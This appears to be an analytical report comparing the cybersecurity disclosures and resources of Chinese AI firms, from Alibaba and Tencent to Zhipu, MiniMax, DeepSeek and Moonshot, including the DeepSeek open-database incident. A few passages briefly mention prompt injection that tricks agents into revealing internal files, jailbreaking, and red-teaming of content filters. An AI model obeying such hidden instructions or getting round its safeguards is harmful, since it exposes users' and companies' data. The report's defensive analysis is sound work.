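Taking a building offline when customers depend on it requires spare capacity elsewhere and engineers confident enough to do it, so it is real evidence of resources. But this evidence concerns availability, and a group that can keep services running after losing a building isn't necessarily good at detecting theft.

Alibaba and Tencent both qualify their statements about incidents with the word "material" or "major". Alibaba's Form 20-F reports no cybersecurity threat that has materially affected it or is reasonably likely to, but warns investors that it still faces attacks. A loss of RMB100m from a break-in would be about 0.013% of Tencent's 2025 revenue, so Tencent could reasonably call it immaterial. The theft of an unreleased model might not interrupt operations. Neither company's statement rules out a theft that it failed to detect.

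The documents support the easiest prediction of the resource gap, that Alibaba and Tencent have larger security teams than any of the four startups. This is almost certainly true, because monthly exercises, yearly inspections of every business and specialist reviews of each cloud design need a sizeable permanent staff. The documents don't show whether the teams are large for what they defend, or how much time they spend on AI.

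### What outside auditors examine

An independent firm audits Tencent Cloud every six months and produces a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, a standard report on how a service provider manages its systems. The audit covers security, availability and confidentiality controls. Alibaba Cloud also has SOC reports. Cloud customers can use these reports to check their provider, so a startup that rents machines may know more about the provider's controls than the public.

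How much the large companies' own AI developers benefit from cloud audits depends on where they train their models. If the Hunyuan team trains on Tencent Cloud, auditors have examined the platform it uses. They have less reason to check the team's own folders or which researchers can download a checkpoint, because a cloud audit concentrates on the provider's side of the shared responsibility model. The same is largely true of MiniMax when it rents from Alibaba. If Hunyuan trains any models in other companies' overseas data centres, the Tencent Cloud audit probably doesn't cover that work at all.

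Alibaba also hires an outside firm every year to audit the group's internal controls. The auditors test the basic controls on its computer systems, such as who has access, how staff make changes and how they run the systems day to day. These audits usually concentrate on systems that feed the company's accounts, such as a sales database, so they may not cover a cluster that holds an experimental model, even if the model is worth more to a thief.

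Internal inspections could fill some of this gap. Alibaba's inspectors interview staff, study operating data and run test attacks on each business, then check that the flaws they found were fixed. Tencent reviews its infrastructure and security management at least once a year. Both companies are checking themselves, but their inspectors can examine areas that an outside auditor's contract doesn't cover.

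### Whether group security reaches the AI teams

Tencent says its security policy applies to all business activities. Alibaba says it has a central framework for all its businesses, some of which have added more detailed measures. Taken literally, these statements cover the people who train Tencent's Hunyuan and Alibaba's Qwen models, but it is less clear whether either company enforces the rules on a research cluster as strictly as on a payment system.

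At Tencent, the AI Technical Committee links security staff with AI developers. It assesses the security of AI projects and coordinates technical work between departments. It and the Security Technology Committee appear to report to the same group-level committee, which would give security staff and AI developers a common superior. The AI Technical Committee's members are the technical leads for AI from Tencent's business groups. They know the systems well and can get their teams to cooperate, but some of them may be judging the security of projects they want to release quickly.

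In 2025 Tencent introduced standard procedures for developing, testing and deploying models. This is the clearest sign that its rules cover model development as well as finished products. But the requirements Tencent mentions concern privacy and product compliance. A team could meet them and still leave its model's weights accessible to hundreds of colleagues.

Tencent's technical tools show a similar emphasis. One platform scans AI systems for flaws, including risks in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. A security gateway monitors models in use and blocks attempts to waste computing power, extract data or insert hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour. Both help to protect services such as the Yuanbao chatbot. The measures relevant to training are Tencent's detailed access controls on data and perhaps its "Zero Trust" system, which checks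 users and devices each time they connect instead of trusting everyone on the office network. Tencent doesn't say whether its training clusters use that system.

Alibaba offers somewhat better evidence that inspectors have looked at AI. During the year to March 2026, it issued new rules on AI security and inspected its businesses against them, covering AI in both offices and live systems. By the time of its sustainability report, it had finished inspecting its main businesses and was pressing them to improve. But Alibaba doesn't name the businesses or publish the findings, and the office inspections may have mostly checked whether employees paste confidential documents into chatbots.

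An in-house team at Alibaba Cloud also carries out simulated attacks on AI infrastructure. If Qwen's developers use the same infrastructure, they benefit when the team finds a flaw and it gets fixed. For instance, a weakness in the cloud software that divides up AI chips could threaten both Qwen and paying customers. But the tests may cover only the platform, and not the scripts and shared accounts that researchers set up for themselves.

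That boundary matters because Alibaba's accounts separate its model developers from its cloud business. According to Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), the cloud business and the chip designer T-Head form one segment from the quarter that ended in June 2026. The AI model laboratory, the Qwen consumer business and the workplace product Qwen Office form another. The laboratory and the two Qwen businesses were also outside the cloud segment before the change, in a catch-all segment for other businesses.

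A segment is an accounting category, so the laboratory may share the cloud's networks, login system and security staff. But an audit or a design veto at Alibaba Cloud doesn't necessarily cover the people who build Qwen. The new structure makes the AI businesses' revenue, investment and profit easier to see (Xinhua, *阿里巴巴发布2027财年一季度财报*, 2026), but such segment accounts don't separate security from other spending.

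Basic group rules on training, passwords and yearly inspections therefore probably reach the Qwen and Hunyuan teams. There is much less evidence of protection designed for assets that only AI developers have. Tencent's chapters on security and AI don't describe any controls on model weights. Alibaba mentions weights in connection with ethics. Its reviewers assess whether openly releasing weights, datasets and code could harm people or society, because the group can't easily trace them after release. The board's Sustainability Committee handles this subject, while the Compliance and Risk Committee handles cybersecurity.

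Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret, so they may protect their model weights without describing how. But Tencent publishes its deadline for containing a break-in, and Alibaba lists the types of firewall and monitoring software it uses. A general statement that few employees can copy an unreleased model, or that the central security team monitors the training clusters, would help an attacker no more than those details do.

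## What Zhipu and MiniMax disclose, and what DeepSeek and Moonshot do not

Zhipu and MiniMax became subject to Hong Kong's disclosure rules when they listed there in January 2026. Zhipu began trading on 8 January under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*, and MiniMax followed a day later. ChinaTalk described them as the first two companies in the world to go public with AI as their whole business. Their listing documents and first annual reports are the earliest detailed filings by Chinese AI startups, so outsiders can now compare at least two of the four startups with Alibaba and Tencent.

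Both startups describe committees, teams and safeguards, and both report a clean record for 2025. Neither gives its security headcount or budget in its account of information security. The filings therefore show more about how each company organises security work than about how much it spends.

### Zhipu's security committee

Zhipu coordinates security through a Security, Compliance and Technology Assurance Committee. According to the company's first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), the committee has a chair, a deputy chair and three sub-committees for information security, data security and personal information. Its members come from compliance and the business side. A data security team supervises how the company protects data and personal information.

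Zhipu doesn't say who chairs the committee or whom it reports to, so its authority is hard to judge. A committee under one of the founders could order researchers to close a shared account in the middle of a training run, while one under a compliance manager might only be able to request it.

The committee works through liaisons in each line of business, and Zhipu's training figures give a rough idea of how many there are. The company reported three sessions on data security and customer privacy in 2025, totaling 34 hours and 32 attendances. It also describes three courses. In February, all the liaisons learned to check mobile apps for privacy problems. In August, they studied how to report data security problems, handle emergencies and send data safely between systems. In November, key employees took an outside course for the telecoms and internet industry, and all of them qualified as intermediate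 data security assessors.

If these are the three sessions in the count, and every liaison attended both of the first two, Zhipu can't have had more than 15 liaisons. Fifteen people attending twice make 30 attendances, which leaves two for the November course. This limit depends on those assumptions and includes people who have other jobs in the business, but it is the closest thing to a security headcount that can be drawn from Zhipu's figures. Fifteen liaisons would be about 1.4% of the 1,094 permanent staff the company had at the end of 2025.

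### Zhipu's monitoring, tests and drills

Zhipu reports that it monitors its network around the clock and regularly scans for flaws and runs penetration tests. It encrypts data in storage and in transit, and divides its network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. Employees need multi-factor authentication to log in and receive only the permissions their work requires. Critical systems have one local and one off-site backup.

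Zhipu describes many of the same controls as Alibaba and Tencent but gives less sense of their scale. Its "regular" penetration tests could be monthly or yearly, and it doesn't disclose whether its own employees or an outside firm runs them. Round-the-clock monitoring could mean analysts working in shifts, a contract with a specialist firm, or software that alerts an on-call engineer. These arrangements differ greatly in cost and in how likely they are to catch a careful thief.

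Zhipu also has a "Blue Team" that stages attacks, but the team seems to test whether users can get forbidden content past the filters, not whether attackers can break into the company's cloud. Zhipu lists it among the controls on what its models generate, next to a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. The company also has a second round-the-clock monitoring operation, which follows public opinion.

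In November 2025, Zhipu held several data security drills covering a data breach, tampering with core data, an outsider breaking into a database, and phishing. The phishing drill involved several departments. Zhipu then listed the weaknesses it found and assigned people to follow up on the repairs.

The drills are better evidence than a written policy because they required people to act and exposed faults. But Zhipu doesn't publish the results, which could have included outcome measures such as the share of employees who fell for the fake messages or the time it took to notice the database intruder. Comparing those figures with results from the same drill in 2026 would show whether the repairs had worked.

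None of the four scenarios was specifically about model theft, although the data breach exercise could have included it. Zhipu's information security chapter is mostly about personal information and customer data, and doesn't cover access to unreleased weights or checkpoints. ChinaTalk noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised, among other things, to invest in protecting unreleased weights from intruders and insiders. The chapter doesn't explain how Zhipu has carried this out.

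Zhipu's customers may help explain why it has so much formal structure for a company of its size. According to ChinaTalk, telecoms companies and other public-sector clients supplied 43% of Zhipu's revenue from models installed on customers' own machines in the first nine months of 2025. Public-sector clients prefer this arrangement for privacy reasons, and they often ask suppliers for written policies, certificates and named people in charge. Zhipu would therefore have had a commercial reason to set up a committee even if its managers had worried little about model theft.

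### MiniMax's lawyers, specialists and suppliers

MiniMax treats information security as part of a company-wide risk system with three levels. Business teams prevent and report problems in their daily work, the legal team designs the system and supervises how others carry it out, and internal auditors check whether it works. The board's Audit Committee helps oversee all three levels. MiniMax doesn't describe a separate security committee.

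The legal department gathers information about risks through interviews and questionnaires, and keeps a register of the main ones and their possible triggers. This should work well for risks that managers already know about, such as a new privacy law. It is unlikely to reveal a forgotten test server or a folder of checkpoints that an engineer has made public by mistake, because the people answering the questions don't know about them. Technical staff need to search for such faults.

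MiniMax has teams for monitoring, finding flaws and responding to incidents, and it brings in outside cybersecurity professionals and lawyers. It also has dedicated data protection officers, whose role usually concerns the lawful handling of personal data. The company doesn't give the size of any of these groups. With 415 full-time employees, it could have a team of just two engineers who also maintain the servers. Its round-the-clock monitoring system looks for unacceptable content, and the company doesn't disclose the hours of the staff who watch for intruders.

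MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. It stores the personal data of domestic and overseas users in separate databases and reports that it doesn't transfer personal data between them. This should limit how much an intruder can take in one break-in, but it also means a small staff has to configure, update and monitor two sets of databases.

MiniMax rents its computing power, so much of its protection depends on suppliers. It assesses cloud providers and other outside companies before giving them access, oversees them afterwards, and defines their security duties in contracts. Suppliers must limit confidential information to authorised staff, protect it by technical means, and return or destroy it when an agreement ends. They are liable for compensation if they break the rules.

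Contracts give suppliers a reason to be careful, but compensation can't make a stolen model secret again. MiniMax also had 765 suppliers at the end of 2025, almost two for every full-time employee, so it can't inspect most of them closely. MiniMax says it regularly reviews suppliers on quality, delivery, price and speed of response, but it doesn't mention security. Zhipu has a similar problem, with 1,898 suppliers. It rates them twice a year and can blacklist a supplier that leaks information.

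MiniMax was more open about its weaknesses before its listing, when it had to warn prospective investors about risks. It acknowledged that its security controls might not prevent improper access to personal data or proprietary information, and named employee misconduct and break-ins at its suppliers as possible causes. It also warned that its products change often and may contain faults that appear only when many people use an update, especially after a launch on a tight schedule.

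Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list isn't evidence that any of these problems has occurred. The remark about tight schedules is more informative because it fits the pace at which MiniMax releases models. A fixed launch date gives managers a reason to postpone some security checks.

### How clean the 2025 records are

Zhipu reports that it had no data breaches or cybersecurity incidents in 2025. This is the broadest claim by any of the listed companies, since it has no qualifier such as "material" or "major". Taken literally, it would rule out even one infected laptop or one employee who typed a password into a fake login page. A company of over a thousand people that monitors its network day and night would normally find a few such cases each year. Zhipu probably counts only events above an undisclosed threshold, although it may have had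 an unusually good year or failed to notice some intrusions.

MiniMax makes a narrower claim. It reports no material lawsuits or claims over data, and no material data breaches, violations or related penalties in 2025, though it could still have had smaller breaches.

A denial of "material" incidents rules out smaller losses at MiniMax than at Tencent, however, because investors judge a loss against the size of the business. The RMB100m loss that Tencent could call immaterial would equal about 18% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and MiniMax could hardly leave it out of its report. Company size makes no such difference for an incident with no obvious cost, such as an employee quietly copying unreleased weights.

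Both startups are reporting on themselves. Zhipu took its security information from its own documents and internal statistics, and MiniMax's departments reviewed the data in its sustainability report. MiniMax's board also reviewed the company's risk management and internal controls for 2025 and judged them effective and adequate. That review covered financial, operational and compliance controls, so it may have examined security only briefly. Ernst & Young earned US$421,000 for auditing MiniMax's accounts and nothing for other services, so MiniMax didn't buy a separate security review from its auditor. It may have hired another firm to test its security.

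The records also cover a year when Zhipu in particular had much less to defend, because its business still depended mainly on models installed on customers' own machines. Customers would usually be the ones to discover a break-in on those machines. A clean record for 2025 is some evidence of competence at the old scale, but the 2026 report will be a harder test.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

As private companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have to tell investors who oversees security, how many employees they trained or whether they had a material breach in 2025.

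In the privacy policy for its chatbot Kimi, Moonshot promises to comply with China's Personal Information Protection Law and Data Security Law, and says it has adopted corresponding security measures. This statement is so general that a company could publish it whether it had fifty security engineers or none, so it doesn't help in estimating Moonshot's resources. The policy also concerns users' information, so even a much more detailed version would be unlikely to cover model weights or training code.

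The same problem limits what technical papers can show about DeepSeek's security. A paper on training a model explains the data, design and computing power because other researchers need these to understand the result. It can leave out who could download the checkpoints or who was on call, since researchers don't need those details and a careful company might prefer not to disclose them.

The comparison leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot because they have no filings. Either company could still have a better security team than Zhipu. Job advertisements and past incidents are more likely than official statements to provide evidence about them.

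### How much an omission shows

A company may not disclose how many security staff it has because it wants to keep the number secret, because no rule requires disclosure, or because the number is hard to produce. At a startup, one engineer may manage permissions for part of the week and improve the training software for the rest, and the company may record both jobs as research in its accounts.

Alibaba and Tencent also leave security headcount out of their reports, although both almost certainly have large security teams, so the startups' omission of it doesn't indicate that they are understaffed.

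Other omissions are stronger evidence, and how strong depends on how often companies that take a security measure also mention it. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 out of 100 AI startups run penetration tests, and that 60% of those 70 mention the tests in their annual reports. Then 28 startups test without mentioning it and 30 don't test, so 28 of the 58 startups that don't mention tests, or 48%, do run them. A reader who finds no mention of tests in a startup's report should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it runs them from 70% to 48%, which is far from proof that it doesn't.

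The result is very different for staff numbers. Suppose 70 of the 100 startups have a full-time security team but only 2% of those 70 publish its size. Among the startups that give no number, 69.6% would still have a team, so a missing number lowers the estimated chance that a startup has a team by less than half a percentage point.

Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax doesn't mention penetration tests or security drills in its account of information security. This is weak evidence that MiniMax does less of this work. It is even weaker because MiniMax covers information security in about two pages of its sustainability report, while Zhipu uses about four. MiniMax may have carried out tests that it didn't list.

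### Comparing the training figures

Training is one of the few subjects on which both a large company and a startup publish numbers. Tencent reported training more than 61,000 employees in security and privacy in 2025, while Zhipu reported 32 attendances, so Tencent's figure is about 1,900 times larger. Adjusting for company size doesn't remove the gap, since 61,000 people are about 53% of Tencent's workforce and 32 attendances equal about 3% of Zhipu's. On that basis, Tencent seems to train its staff about 18 times as intensively.

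The comparison is misleading because the two figures cover different kinds of training. Tencent's covers general training for employees across the company, most of whom don't work in security, while Zhipu's covers specialist sessions, mainly for the people who link its security committee to the rest of the business. Zhipu also lists company-wide training among its security measures but doesn't publish how many people took part. If all its employees had completed a short online course, its share would be 100%, compared with Tencent's 53%.

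The units also differ, because Tencent counts people and Zhipu counts attendances. Someone who went to all three Zhipu sessions is counted three times, so the 32 attendances could represent as few as 11 people.

Zhipu's 34 hours are also ambiguous. If they are the combined length of the three sessions, the average session lasted more than 11 hours, which is plausible if the certificate course ran for several days. If Zhipu added up the hours of everyone who attended, each attendance lasted little more than an hour on average. The first reading is more likely, because an hour seems too short for a group that included people earning a professional qualification.

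Alibaba's 12 specialist sessions are more comparable to Zhipu's three. Alibaba has about 120 times as many employees but held only four times as many sessions, which makes Zhipu look unusually diligent. This comparison is no more reliable than the first, because an Alibaba session may have had ten attendees or a thousand. A fair comparison would require the number of security specialists at each company and the hours of training each specialist received.

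The table lists the main disclosures of the five listed companies. "Not given" refers to each company's own description of its security work. Baidu has to describe its cybersecurity management in its Form 20-F, so the dashes in its row mark gaps in the comparison and aren't evidence of weak security or a failure to disclose.

| Company and period | Who oversees security | Monitoring and testing | Training | Incidents | Security staff and budget |
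|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (year to March 2026) | Board committee and a committee of senior managers | Yearly inspection of every business; 9 cybersecurity drills | All staff train and sit tests; 12 specialist sessions | No major data leak | Not given |
| Tencent (2025) | Two security committees, one made up of senior executives | Yearly tests of all information systems; monthly exercises | More than 61,000 employees | None with a material effect on operations | Not given |
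| Baidu | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu (2025) | Security committee with three sub-committees | Round-the-clock network monitoring; regular penetration tests; drills in November | 3 specialist sessions, 34 hours, 32 attendances | No data breaches or cybersecurity incidents | Not given |
| MiniMax (2025) | Company-wide risk system that the legal team coordinates and the Audit Committee helps oversee | Teams for monitoring, finding flaws and responding to incidents; outside specialists | Security and privacy training for staff, without figures | No material data breaches | Not given |

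## Job postings, security laboratories and bug-reporting programmes

Besides company filings, job advertisements, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and published research can also provide information about security teams. These sources are useful for studying ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot because private companies produce them too. But each source depends on more than the size of a security team.

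### What job postings can measure

Wu and colleagues collected 1,604 job postings from the careers sites of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba on 23 June 2026, when DeepSeek had 47 openings. Their published breakdown sorts jobs by field, such as coding agents, robotics and speech, and has no category for security. The study also leaves out Tencent and Baidu. The data therefore can't show whether large companies were hiring more security staff than startups, though they show what kind of people Chinese developers look for.

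The Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of work experience, compared with 5.5 years at leading American developers. The study's notes are inconsistent about how it treated postings that state no requirement. Counting only postings that give a number raises the Chinese average to 3.4 years and leaves the American average at 5.5. Nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering jobs were for campus recruits, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company hires on ability, not experience.

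A preference for young recruits probably matters more in some security jobs than in others. A talented graduate can find flaws in code or write software that manages permissions. Leading the response to a break-in is harder to learn outside work, because it involves decisions such as whether to shut down a service while customers are using it. A large company can pair graduates with people who have handled dozens of incidents, but a young startup may have no such people. However, the averages cover technical jobs in general, so a company that hires graduates to train models might still require its head of security to have ten years' experience.

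Job openings also reflect hiring rather than the size of the existing team. A large company with 200 security employees, 10% annual turnover and a three-month wait to fill each vacancy would have about five openings at any time. A startup trying to triple its two-person security team would have four. A count on a single day would make the two companies look almost equal, although one team is a hundred times larger. A company with no openings may have a full team or no plans to build one.

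A sample of only 47 postings could also miss security jobs by chance. If 2% of DeepSeek's hiring were for security, such a sample would include about one security job on average, and there would be a 39% chance that it included none.

Job postings can also make a startup look more serious about security than a large company's AI team simply because the startup has no parent company to hire for it. Wu and colleagues point out that ByteDance's Seed and Alibaba's Qwen are research teams that may leave sales and marketing to their parent companies. The teams may also rely on their parents for security. Alibaba's central Security Department might hire an engineer to protect Qwen's training clusters through an advertisement that doesn't mention Qwen, while Moonshot would list the same job on its own careers page.

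Individual advertisements would be better evidence than totals if they described the work. A job managing encryption keys and access to checkpoints would suggest that a company is building protection for its weights, while a job testing a chatbot's answers would not, even though both might have *anquan* in the title. Seniority matters because a company hiring its first head of security is at an earlier stage than one hiring its tenth malware analyst. The date also matters, since an advertisement from early 2025 would predate most of the growth in Zhipu's online business.

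MiniMax's overseas hiring could both weaken and strengthen its security. The company had 16 openings in San Francisco and others in cities including London, Dubai, Tokyo and Mexico City. Every new office adds devices and accounts that an intruder could use. But if MiniMax gave some of the overseas jobs to security staff, it would need fewer people on night shifts. In summer, nine to five in San Francisco is midnight to eight in the morning in Shanghai, so an engineer in San Francisco could watch the systems during China's night.

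### How Tencent pays outsiders to find flaws

A security response centre is a company office that receives reports of security flaws from outside researchers and often gives them a reward, called a bug bounty. Having one suggests that a company has security resources, because staff must read each report, reproduce the flaw and persuade a product team to fix it.

Tencent has published rules for its security response centre since October 2012. The eighteenth version, Tencent's *TSRC 漏洞处理和评分标准* (2025), took effect on 27 June 2025. Tencent divides its products into three tiers and bases each reward on the product's tier and the severity of the flaw.

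| Severity | Core products (RMB) | Key products (RMB) | Other products (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12,870–14,300 | 8,640–9,600 | 810–900 |
| High | 4,020–5,360 | 2,700–3,600 | 330–440 |
| Medium | 525–875 | 270–450 | 75–125 |
| Low | 110–220 | 60–120 | 20–40 |

The Yuanbao chatbot and Yuanqi, a platform for building AI agents, are core products, like Weixin and Tencent Cloud's basic computing and storage services. The cloud's AI and big-data services are one tier lower, so reporting a critical flaw in them earns about a third less. Researchers therefore have as much financial reason to examine Yuanbao as to examine Weixin. These reward tiers are stronger evidence that the group's security work covers an AI product than a general statement that its security policy applies to all business activities.

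A high-quality report of a critical flaw also earns a bonus, which for core products is at least RMB30,000 after tax. Someone who found a way to take over a server behind Yuanbao could therefore earn more than RMB42,000. Tencent also pays for evidence that an intruder has already broken into one of its servers or copied a database, which can alert it to attacks that its own monitoring missed.

Staff at the centre confirm each report within one working day and reach a decision on the most serious flaws within three. Product teams then normally fix critical and high-risk flaws within 24 hours, which is slower than the two-hour target in Tencent's ESG report. The two time limits may be compatible if Tencent counts a temporary block as addressing the flaw and allows longer for a permanent repair. A report that arrives on a Friday evening could wait until Monday for confirmation unless the centre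 treats it as an emergency.

Tencent also rejects reports about a publicly known flaw in a basic software component if the flaw has been public for less than three months and the company is already rolling out a fix. It would hardly need this rule if every team installed fixes within days, which suggests that keeping such a large group up to date is hard. A startup with far fewer systems could install fixes sooner with a much smaller staff.

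Tencent's rules cover AI products better than the models behind them. Tencent classes a leak as critical when it seriously exposes the identities of users on Weixin, QQ or a platform of similar size. A leak of a source-code archive containing sensitive information counts as medium and earns a reward of at most RMB875. Model weights don't appear in the rules. A researcher who took control of a server holding an unreleased Hunyuan model could claim a critical-level reward for compromising the server. Someone who found the same model in an open folder might receive much less, depending on how Tencent classed the mistake.

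Tencent's rewards for reporting server-side request forgery could still help to protect weights. Training clusters usually sit on an internal network, so an outsider has to get past a public server first. In server-side request forgery, an attacker tricks a public server into sending requests to machines inside the network. Tencent normally pays RMB3,150 for a flaw that lets the attacker read the full replies, whichever product contains it, so researchers have a reason to test obscure products as well as famous ones. A neglected website could be a way into a research cluster if nothing separates the two.

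Tencent says employees can also report incidents, flaws or suspicious activity to the centre through a special account on WeCom, its workplace messaging app. A report immediately starts the emergency procedure. So a Hunyuan researcher who notices a strange login can reach the same specialists as someone who works on payments, even if the AI team has no security staff of its own.

Tencent doesn't accept reports about harmful answers or other problems with the content of prompts and responses. Such exclusions are common. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and only three accepted reports of it. Of the ten that mentioned model extraction, or stealing a model, nine accepted reports. Most companies, like Tencent,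 didn't mention model extraction.

### Reporting a flaw to the other companies

Tencent requires researchers to follow an industry-wide testing code for security response centres, so such centres appear to be common in China. But each company sets its own scope and rewards, so Tencent's rules do not show what Alibaba, Baidu or ByteDance would pay for a flaw in Qwen, ERNIE or Doubao.

ByteDance has a private bug bounty for its workplace product Lark on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Lark's *Reporting security vulnerabilities* also gives an email address for reports. Only the first person to report a flaw can earn a reward, and participants need permission to discuss flaws, even resolved ones. ByteDance must therefore have people who handle outside reports for at least one product. The programme isn't evidence that researchers can earn rewards for flaws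 in Doubao, and because it is private, outsiders can't count the flaws found through it.

In its December 2025 transparency index, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) looked for policies that specifically cover AI models. In the *Alibaba Transparency Report*, Qwen 3 scores zero for a public bug bounty, a process for reporting flaws in the model, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. DeepSeek-R1 has the same three zeros in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, so on this evidence the large company was no more open to reports about its model than the startup.

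The zeros show only a lack of public information. A company could have earned the point for a bug bounty by stating that it didn't have one. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't submit their own answers. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index team prepared both reports, and it may have missed something on a Chinese-language page. Alibaba could score zero for Qwen 3 while paying well for reports of flaws in its shops or cloud.

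The lack of legal protection may discourage some researchers. DeepSeek's terms forbid users to interfere with or attack its services, systems, networks and models, so testing them without permission is risky. Still, DeepSeek can respond quickly without a formal programme. Brodsky notes in *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue* that the company promptly closed a serious exposure after the security firm Wiz reported it.

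MiniMax appears to have a basic process for reporting security flaws in OpenRoom, one of its open-source projects. In an unofficial copy of its *Security Policy*, the company asks researchers to email the maintainers and promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and reply in detail within five business days. It offers public credit but doesn't mention money. The copy shows no email address, which would make it hard to submit a report. Even if the copy is accurate, the policy is for one project, and a researcher couldn't learn from it where to report an exposed database of Talkie conversations.

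None of the four startups has an easy-to-find official page for reporting flaws in its main products. It would be unusual for all four to lack one. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the AI companies in their sample, but at only 8% of those that provide models. If the four startups were drawn at random from those model providers, the chance that all four lacked a channel would be about one in 24,000. They aren't a random sample, and young Chinese companies may have different habits. Still, it seems likely that at least one of the four accepts reports somewhere that outsiders rarely look.

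A reporting channel is of little use if researchers can't find it, and making it visible would cost almost nothing. Rewards are also cheap compared with staff. If MiniMax received ten critical reports in a year and paid Tencent's highest standard reward plus the minimum bonus for each, it would spend about RMB443,000, or roughly US$64,000. That is around 3% of the US$2.0m cost of the hypothetical round-the-clock monitoring team.

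Checking the reports would probably cost more than paying rewards for them. If a company received 500 reports a year and each took three hours to check, the work would take 1,500 hours, most of one employee's working year. Many reports would be mistaken or trivial, which is why Tencent rejects the output of automatic scanners unless the reporter can prove that the flaw causes harm. Assigning one person to this work full-time would burden a security team of three, but MiniMax and Zhipu could easily pay for another employee.

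### Whether research laboratories protect the company's own models

Some large internet companies also employ researchers to look for flaws in software that many other organisations use. Tencent's Keen and Xuanwu laboratories are well-known examples. Their researchers could help protect Hunyuan, but only if they work on the systems where Tencent trains and stores it.

Tencent was still doing this kind of research in 2026. On 9 April it published *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), about flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. Two days earlier, the American AI developer Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing with 45 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Tencent began its post with this news and a prediction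 from security experts that models with downloadable weights might catch up within six months.

Finding 33 unknown flaws takes skill, and if Tencent's own machines run the affected software, it can protect them before attackers learn of the flaws. How much this helps an AI team depends on the software, since a browser flaw matters mainly for employees' laptops, while a flaw in a training cluster's software could expose a model. The number of flaws is therefore better evidence of Tencent's research ability than of how well Hunyuan is protected.

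In its ESG report, Tencent lists research on AI safety and security topics including value alignment (making a model act on human values), privacy, deepfake detection, the security of AI agents, and risks from AI-generated content. It doesn't list the theft of model weights. Most of the listed research concerns how a model behaves or what people do with it. Agent security is closer to protecting the company itself, since an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that trick an agent into revealing internal files it has access to.

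Tencent also reports numerous large-scale internal security drills to make its AI systems more robust and reliable. These would be its researchers' best opportunity to defend the company's own models, but Tencent doesn't say whether the drills tested Yuanbao's ability to stay online and give acceptable answers or an intruder's ability to reach Hunyuan's checkpoints.

Security laboratories may do more internal work than their publications suggest. Publicising a flaw in another company's product attracts recruits and impresses cloud security customers, while managers would rather not disclose a flaw in their own training cluster. Tencent says its security research protects both its own operations and its cloud customers, but doesn't say how the work is divided between them.

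Alibaba's in-house team that simulates attacks on AI infrastructure is closer to what a model developer needs, even if it never publishes a discovery. At any of the large companies, including Baidu and ByteDance, a security laboratory helps the AI unit most if its researchers are allowed to attack the clusters that hold the company's models.

AI may reduce the advantage of having a security laboratory. Zhipu already uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, and it could run the same tools on its own code for little more than the cost of computing power. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also build capable models, so they could do the same without hiring dozens of specialists. They would still need engineers to separate real flaws from false alarms, write fixes and install them without ruining a training run. If a model produced 300 plausible warnings overnight, a startup with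 three security engineers would have 100 each to check, while a large company could divide them among many teams.

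## Recorded security failures at both groups

Public security failures are evidence of how well a company's defences work in practice. They matter most for DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance, which publish little about their security. But a failure becomes public only if someone notices it and discloses it, and both depend on more than the quality of the company's defences.

### DeepSeek's open database

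In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the company's systems from outside. They found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that anyone on the internet could reach. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot itself and a service status page. The researchers then checked for ports, or numbered entry points on a server, that ordinary websites don't use. Two of these led to a database that required no password, which the researchers had found within minutes.

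The database ran on ClickHouse, open-source software that companies often use to store logs of a service's activity. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys, the names of internal services and the folder structure. Anyone who found the database could take full control of it by typing commands into a web browser. Depending on the settings, an intruder might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. Wiz listed the tables but ran no more intrusive commands, for ethical reasons, so nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much more access an intruder could have gained.

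InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* (2025) overstates the size of the leak. It mentions millions of lines of chat logs, whereas Wiz counted just over a million entries of all kinds, only some of them chats. A million entries in about three weeks is very little for a chatbot at the top of the app stores, so the database probably covered only part of DeepSeek's traffic. One of its addresses began with "dev", a common label for development machines, so engineers may have set it up for their own work and forgotten that outsiders could reach it.

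Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. DeepSeek did not answer questions from Communications of the ACM for *AI and Cybersecurity*. In that article, Golan Yosef, chief security officer of the testing firm Pynt, said that anyone from an unskilled hobbyist to a state-sponsored group could have accessed the database. Yosef said the usual precautions are to keep such databases on an internal network and to run software that constantly checks for risky settings.

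These precautions cost little. One engineer with free tools could check 30 addresses for unexpected open ports in an afternoon. A lack of money is therefore a less likely explanation for the failure than that nobody at DeepSeek had this job, or that whoever had it was busy with other work. The quick repair shows that someone had the authority and skill to fix the problem once Wiz pointed it out.

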